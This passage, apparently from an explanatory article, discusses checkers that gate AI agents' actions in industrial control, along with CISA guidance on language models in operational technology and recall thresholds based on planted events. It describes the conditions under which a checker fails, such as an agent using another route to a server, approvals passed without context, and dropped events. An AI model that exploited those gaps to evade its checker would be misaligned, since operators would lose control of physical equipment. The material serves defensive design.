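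A checker can prevent a bad action only if it is able to block it. Ferrando proves that a checker prevents unsafe actions if every action passes through it, it sees what has actually been completed, it rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection or a failure blocks the action. The first condition fails if an agent has another route to the same server, and the second can fail if two actions happen at the same moment.

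The rules also need the right information. If the checker receives only "approved" and not which incident the approval was for, it can accept approval for one repair as permission for another. Filtering out events that look irrelevant can cause a subtler error. If a rule requires approval within the last six events and the software drops routine ones, an approval older than that can still pass.

Designers have to decide, for each type of action, what happens when the checker fails. A system that "fails open" carries on without it, and one that "fails closed" blocks the action. A repair to a live server should usually wait, but a fire alert should go out anyway, since an unchecked alert does less harm than no alert.

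Ferrando tested the checker in controlled examples, so there is no evidence yet of how much it helps in daily use. A checker can establish that the alerting software called the backup after 95 seconds, but it can't tell that the model overlooked a fire unless another sensor reports one. It therefore makes the delivery and escalation of alerts more trustworthy, but not the model's recognition of events.

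### Official guidance on language models in industrial control

The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and traffic signals. The nine agencies behind it come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible information. They say language models are typically used in business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models are more common near the equipment.

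Whether this rules out a language-model monitor depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. A monitor that only adds alerts to those from existing alarms leaves the safety decision to the operator, but one that closes alerts decides that the operator won't see them. If an alert concerns a pressure vessel, closing it seems clearly to be a safety decision. By that reading, a plant could let a language model raise safety alarms but not suppress them. The agencies don't make this distinction themselves, but it fits their advice and has little downside where false alerts are few.

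But the agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further errors. They advise plants to find out how often the system raises false alarms and misses real events, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. They want operators to practise checking AI output by other means, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses.

The guidance also calls for limits at which a plant goes back to conventional automation or manual work, but leaves the plant to set the numbers. A plant could base one limit on planted events. For example, it might require the shift supervisor to take the monitor out of service and start patrols if the monitor finds fewer than 85 of the last 100 planted events. A monitor with a true recall of 95% would almost never fail this check by chance, while one with a true recall of 80% would fail it about nine times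 in ten.
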